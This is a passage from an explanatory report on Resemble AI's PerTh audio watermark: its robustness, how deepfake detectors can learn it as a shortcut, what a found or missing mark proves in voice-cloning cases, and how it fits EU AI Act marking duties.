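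Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks other than PerTh under 109 configurations of distortion and found that none withstood them all. None of the nine watermarks' designers had claimed that their mark would survive being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Zhong and colleagues didn't test PerTh this way, so it remains uncertain whether the mark would survive when a phone records another device's playback.

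Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, included PerTh among the ten watermarks in a dataset of about 126,500 hours. They used the dataset to build a general detector, which looks for any watermark without needing that watermark's own decoder. They trained the detector on six of the watermarks and tested it on three others. PerTh was in neither group, and they reported no separate result for it. On clips with unfamiliar marks, the detector scored about 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a general detector of this kind can't replace PerTh's own decoder.

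### When deepfake detectors learn the mark

A deepfake detector can learn to treat PerTh as a sign of fakery if the fakes in its training data carry the mark and the real recordings don't. Müller and Debus (2026) tested this in *The Watermark Shortcut*. Müller works at both Resemble AI and Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute.

The researchers trained two detectors on the same public collection of real and fake speech. They added PerTh to every fake in one detector's training data and left the other's unmarked as a control. They then tested both on 71,237 clips, varying which clips carried the mark. The table gives the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags.

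| Marked clips in the test | Control | Detector trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

A developer who tested only on marked fakes would see the 0.7% error as excellent performance. With unmarked fakes, the error rose to 31.2%. When only the real speech carried the mark, the error passed 50%, so the detector was ranking real speech as more suspicious than fakes. The control's results changed far less, which rules out the explanation that the mark itself makes speech sound synthetic. Müller and Debus found the same pattern in two other detector designs.

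At a fixed threshold, the detector trained on marked fakes flagged 58% of real recordings carrying PerTh as fake, compared with 0.3% for the control detector. But at that threshold the control also missed 37% of unmarked fakes, while the detector trained on marked fakes missed 80%.

The problem also appeared, in a milder form, in a commercial detector whose vendor the paper doesn't name. Adding PerTh to 100 real English recordings raised the number it flagged as fake from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech from Chatterbox and related generators, which apply PerTh by default. The detector still caught nearly all fakes, with or without a mark.

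A difference of nine recordings is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Among the other marks, SilentCipher raised the count to 10, AudioSeal raised it to 7, and WavMark lowered it to 0. Some of this variation could be chance. The laboratory experiment is much stronger evidence for the cause, because its two detectors differed only in their training data.

People can mark real speech without intending to deceive anyone. Resemble AI has encouraged publishers to mark human-read audiobooks, for example, and a detector that associates the mark with fake speech would be more likely to call those recordings fake.

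The remedy is to train the detector on data in which the mark does not predict whether a clip is fake. Müller and Debus retrained their detector on two copies of the original data, one unmarked and one with PerTh on every clip, real and fake. Marking real speech then changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. On unmarked clips, the equal error rate was 14.4%, close to the control's 13.8%. They tested this only in the laboratory, so a buyer of a commercial detector should ask whether its training data included marked recordings of real people.

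## What a mark can prove about a cloned voice

If a PerTh decoder finds a mark, either someone ran the sound through a PerTh encoder or the result is a false alarm. An investigator needs other evidence to establish who ran the encoder and whether the speech they marked was synthetic.

### When the decoder finds a mark

A clip with the older mark may come from Resemble AI's own service or from a copy of Chatterbox on anyone's computer. It may also be a real recording that someone marked afterwards, since the encoder is public.

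Resemble AI now applies the newer mark to every file that customers send to its watermarking API, and only the original model is open source. A newer mark therefore points either to someone with access to the company's service or to a customer running the software on its own premises. For each marking job, the API creates a record with an identifier, a time and the address of the source file. That record could lead to an account if the company still has it.

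However, the account may not lead to a person. The page with Meade's launch post offers free accounts with full API access and no credit card. Older clones may be easier to trace through payment records, since a custom voice clone from Resemble AI cost $1 at the time of the Consumer Reports test, according to NBC Miami.

Chatterbox has no user accounts, so an investigator has to start with the social media account that posted the clip or the phone number used to play it. If police then find Chatterbox and a sample of the victim's voice on a suspect's computer, the mark helps link the clip to that software.

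Finding either version of the mark in a recording doesn't prove that the speech is synthetic. The Resemble AI API marks any audio file that a customer submits, whether a person or a machine produced the speech. Someone caught on tape could also use the free encoder to mark a copy of the recording, then claim that the mark proves it is fake. The best evidence against this claim is an earlier copy without the mark. A deepfake detector may also help, provided it hasn't learned to treat PerTh as a sign of fakery.

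A 16-bit message could point to one customer or system, but the standard API can't embed one in audio. Even where a customer has arranged for such messages, they are neither secret nor signed, so investigators should treat a message as a lead to check against the customer's records.

A mark that is only present or absent can't by itself show who issued a file, whether the file is AI-generated, altered or authentic, or whether anyone has tampered with it. Resemble AI claims in its marketing that a marked file can show all of this. But the same mark goes on human and synthetic speech, and it is built to survive editing, so its presence is no evidence that a clip is unedited. Signed metadata can show more of this if it is still attached.

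Resemble AI's *Media Watermarking* argues that a yes-or-no reading is more defensible in a rights dispute than a detector's probability score. But the watermark decoder also calculates a score, which it compares with a threshold to produce that reading. A "yes" is easier to present in court than the score, but it is no more certain.

### When the decoder finds nothing

A missing mark leaves at least four explanations, each of which calls for different evidence.

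| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Another company's generator made the clip | A positive result from that company's own checker, or its account records |
| Someone ran Chatterbox without the mark | The software, the voice sample or the unmarked output on a suspect's computer |
| Handling destroyed the mark | A mark in an earlier or cleaner copy |
| The speech is real | The original recording, phone records or a witness to the conversation |

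A deepfake detector can help separate the last explanation from the others, although it also makes errors. Resemble AI offers banks a way to prove that a disputed transaction used "an authentic voice, not a synthetic clone", but a missing PerTh mark can't prove that.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide to the company's own checking tool, advises users to treat a negative result as an absence of evidence, to check the original file where possible, and not to infer an account or individual creator from a positive result. This advice applies equally well to PerTh.

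The hosted decoder is a poor fit for confidential evidence because an investigator has to put the clip at a web address that Resemble AI can reach without logging in. A temporary signed link limits the exposure. The file also can't exceed 25 MB. The free decoder runs offline but detects only the older mark, so checking a confidential clip for both versions requires the company's on-premises software.

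### Marking by default in open-source software

Chatterbox's default watermarking is little trouble for an honest user, since the mark is free, inaudible by design and needs no setup. The default also marks speech from people who would never have added a mark themselves. Some developers who adapt the software make an effort to keep the watermark. SceneWorks, which published the converted copy of PerTh on Hugging Face, uses it to mark voice clones from its own version of Chatterbox, written in a different programming language.

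Anyone can change open-source code, so someone planning a fraud can leave the watermark off. PerTh runs as a separate step after speech generation, and the generator works without it. Marking speech by default is therefore much better for labelling ordinary use than for catching a careful impostor.

Image generators show how easily a default watermark can disappear even when nobody intends to deceive. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, created at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems and looked for machine-readable marks. They found marks in eight of the ten systems whose operators had built their own models, but in only two of the ten they tested on Hugging Face, where developers share open models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include an invisible watermark in some of their open models, but the researchers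 couldn't detect it in many services built on those companies' models. Some of these services may have applied the mark and then lost it in later processing.

One possible remedy is to build the mark into the generation process, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think could be valuable for open-source models. That would make the mark harder to drop by accident, but it wouldn't change the copies of Chatterbox that people have already downloaded.

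The second objection is that even if every copy of Chatterbox marked its output, an impostor could use a different generator, as the maker of the fake Biden recording did. Resemble AI's *A multimodal watermark for every piece of content you generate* addresses this by pairing the watermark with the company's deepfake detector, which doesn't need a mark. The company also had its consent check for clones made on its own service.

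This division of labour is sensible, but the detector can be wrong, and the consent check never applied to Chatterbox.

### Independent checks and real cases

Consumer Reports compared Resemble AI with Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify in its 2025 test. The investigators, quoted by Biometric Update, credited Descript and Resemble AI with making non-consensual clones more difficult and added that "imperfect safeguards are better than none". NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard the only somewhat effective one. Descript requires a recording of a specific consent statement, which an impostor is unlikely to have unless another service has already cloned the voice. Resemble AI's requirement that audio be recorded live didn't stop the investigators.

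The comparison ranks Resemble AI above most of its competitors at preventing misuse, but not first. It covers how easily a customer can clone a voice without permission, so it provides no evidence on whether PerTh helps anyone trace the clone later.

PerTh's value to investigators also has not been demonstrated in real cases. Neither Meade's launch post nor the company's watermarking pages describe a fraud or impersonation case in which someone read a PerTh mark. Their main example of its use is the Warhol documentary, whose producers had no reason to hide that the voice was synthetic. Meade says the company still lacks real-world case studies of the explicit mark. PerTh may have helped in cases that never became public.

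### Towards a shared check

An investigator rarely knows which generator made a clip, so a check that covers many companies would be far more useful than a PerTh decoder alone. C2PA is one way to provide this, since any company can sign a record in the same format and any compatible software can read it and identify the signer. But the record is easily lost when a clip circulates.

A second route is for companies to adopt the same watermark. ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID to its speech in June 2026, as Sood (2026) reported on 26 June in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. It started with text-to-speech from free users and planned to cover the rest of its audio products during July. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, none of its audio from before June carries the mark, so a negative result can't show whether an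 older clip came from ElevenLabs.

Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that ElevenLabs can trace clips to the user who generated them, and that nobody can copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate. Open-source PerTh can't match either claim, and its encoder will mark any recording, so nobody needs to copy a mark. If Fletcher's second claim holds, finding the ElevenLabs mark is much stronger evidence that speech is synthetic than finding PerTh's, but he doesn't give test results for that claim.

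According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, OpenAI also puts SynthID in its images and audio, but adds C2PA metadata only to the images. The EBU reports that Google has put its own SynthID check into Gemini, Chrome and Search.

There is not yet a shared detector for the common watermark. ElevenLabs' free detector is for audio from ElevenLabs, and OpenAI's tool covers only OpenAI's content and accepts at most 60 seconds of audio. An investigator may therefore have to submit the same clip to each.

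Resemble AI presents its own decoder as the solution, claiming that one pass reports the customer's identifier, any C2PA signature and any SynthID mark. But the documented API response for audio contains no customer identifier and no C2PA result, and its yes-or-no answer for SynthID doesn't name the company whose generator made the clip. After a "yes", the investigator would still have to contact Google, ElevenLabs and OpenAI in turn.

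Resemble AI also claims that it attaches a C2PA record to every file it marks and that the watermark serves as a fallback if the record is lost. The API documentation doesn't mention the record, so customers who need it should check a marked file with independent C2PA software. Fletcher hopes to use SynthID to reattach lost C2PA records to clips, but this requires a mark that can lead to the right record. PerTh's mark is only present or absent, so it can't be used to restore a lost record this way.

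### What EU law requires of synthetic speech

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (reproduced in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

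The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set two starting dates. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both dates have passed. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

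Anyone who deploys a system to make deepfakes has a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial, clearly and no later than the listener's first exposure to it. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. Listeners can't hear PerTh's mark, so a company that publishes a cloned voice also needs an announcement or a label. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the amendment didn't postpone this duty.

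Rijsbosch and colleagues read Article 50 as covering systems, such as apps and web tools, but not the bare models inside them. On that reading, a developer who builds a voice app on the Chatterbox model must make sure the app's output is marked, even if the app is released as open source. The rule reaches legitimate businesses, but fraudsters are unlikely to obey it.

To implement the rule, the code of practice calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in audio that can circulate online. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says only C2PA meets the criteria. A company may use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

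The code is voluntary. The European Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that choose another method must show that it works. The Commission has also written guidelines on the scope of Article 50 and approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

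### Resemble AI's compliance claims

Several of Resemble AI's statements about Article 50 go further than the law or the code.

| Resemble AI's claim | What the texts provide |
|---|---|
| All AI-generated media must carry a mark by 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Meade wrote in June, before the amendment took effect. |
| Article 50 requires two independent layers | The article doesn't specify a number. The voluntary code calls for two in most cases. |
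| Article 50 requires a system identifier in the mark | The article doesn't mention one. The code requires metadata on whether content is AI-generated or manipulated and makes richer provenance information optional. |
| A C2PA record "satisfies" Article 50 | Under the code, signed metadata is normally only one of the two layers. |
| Support for ONNX, a format for running neural networks on different devices, "handles interoperability" | The code is concerned with whether different marking and detection methods work together. ONNX doesn't let another company's checker read PerTh. |

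Resemble AI says its watermarking product complies with the AI Act. But under the code, a company that buys marking software remains responsible for its own output. Resemble AI has signed both sections of the code. The first is for companies whose systems generate the content, though the European Commission also lets vendors of marking tools sign it. Signatories commit to following the code, but under its terms, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

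Article 50 requires synthetic speech to be detectable as synthetic, but PerTh is also used on human recordings. If the same present-or-absent mark appears on human-read audiobooks, finding it doesn't show that the speech is synthetic. The provider then has to rely on the metadata, which is more likely to be lost than the watermark. A separate mark for synthetic speech would solve this.

Meade cites research showing that "only 38% of AI generators" have adequate watermarking as a reason to buy PerTh Multimodal. The figure comes from Rijsbosch and colleagues and covers only image generators, so it provides no estimate for voice generators. They found marks in 19 of the 50 systems. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; one of these systems used both. In five systems, the watermark appeared in only some of the images. The study also predates the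 legal duty by more than a year.

### An objection to mandatory marking

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the EU is solving the wrong problem and that the feared wave of deception by deepfakes never really arrived. He writes that marks will instead give people who are hostile to any use of AI a tool for accusing others, and will mostly hurt those who use it responsibly. A mark shows only whether someone used AI, not how they used it.

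He is writing mainly about text, where an AI system may only have corrected a person's own words. But the objection also applies to PerTh, whose implicit mark is the same whether a fraudster cloned someone else's voice or a narrator used a clone of their own voice to fix one sentence. This weakens the claim that default marking has no downside for honest users.

Masnick's claim about the threat is less convincing for voices. Consumer Reports notes that scammers have already used synthetic speech to impersonate relatives in distress, and a listener on the phone has little besides the voice to judge by. Masnick accepts that marking could make some sense if deepfakes are the problem. But PerTh can't warn someone during such a call unless software is checking the call for the mark, and a scammer can choose a generator that doesn't add it.
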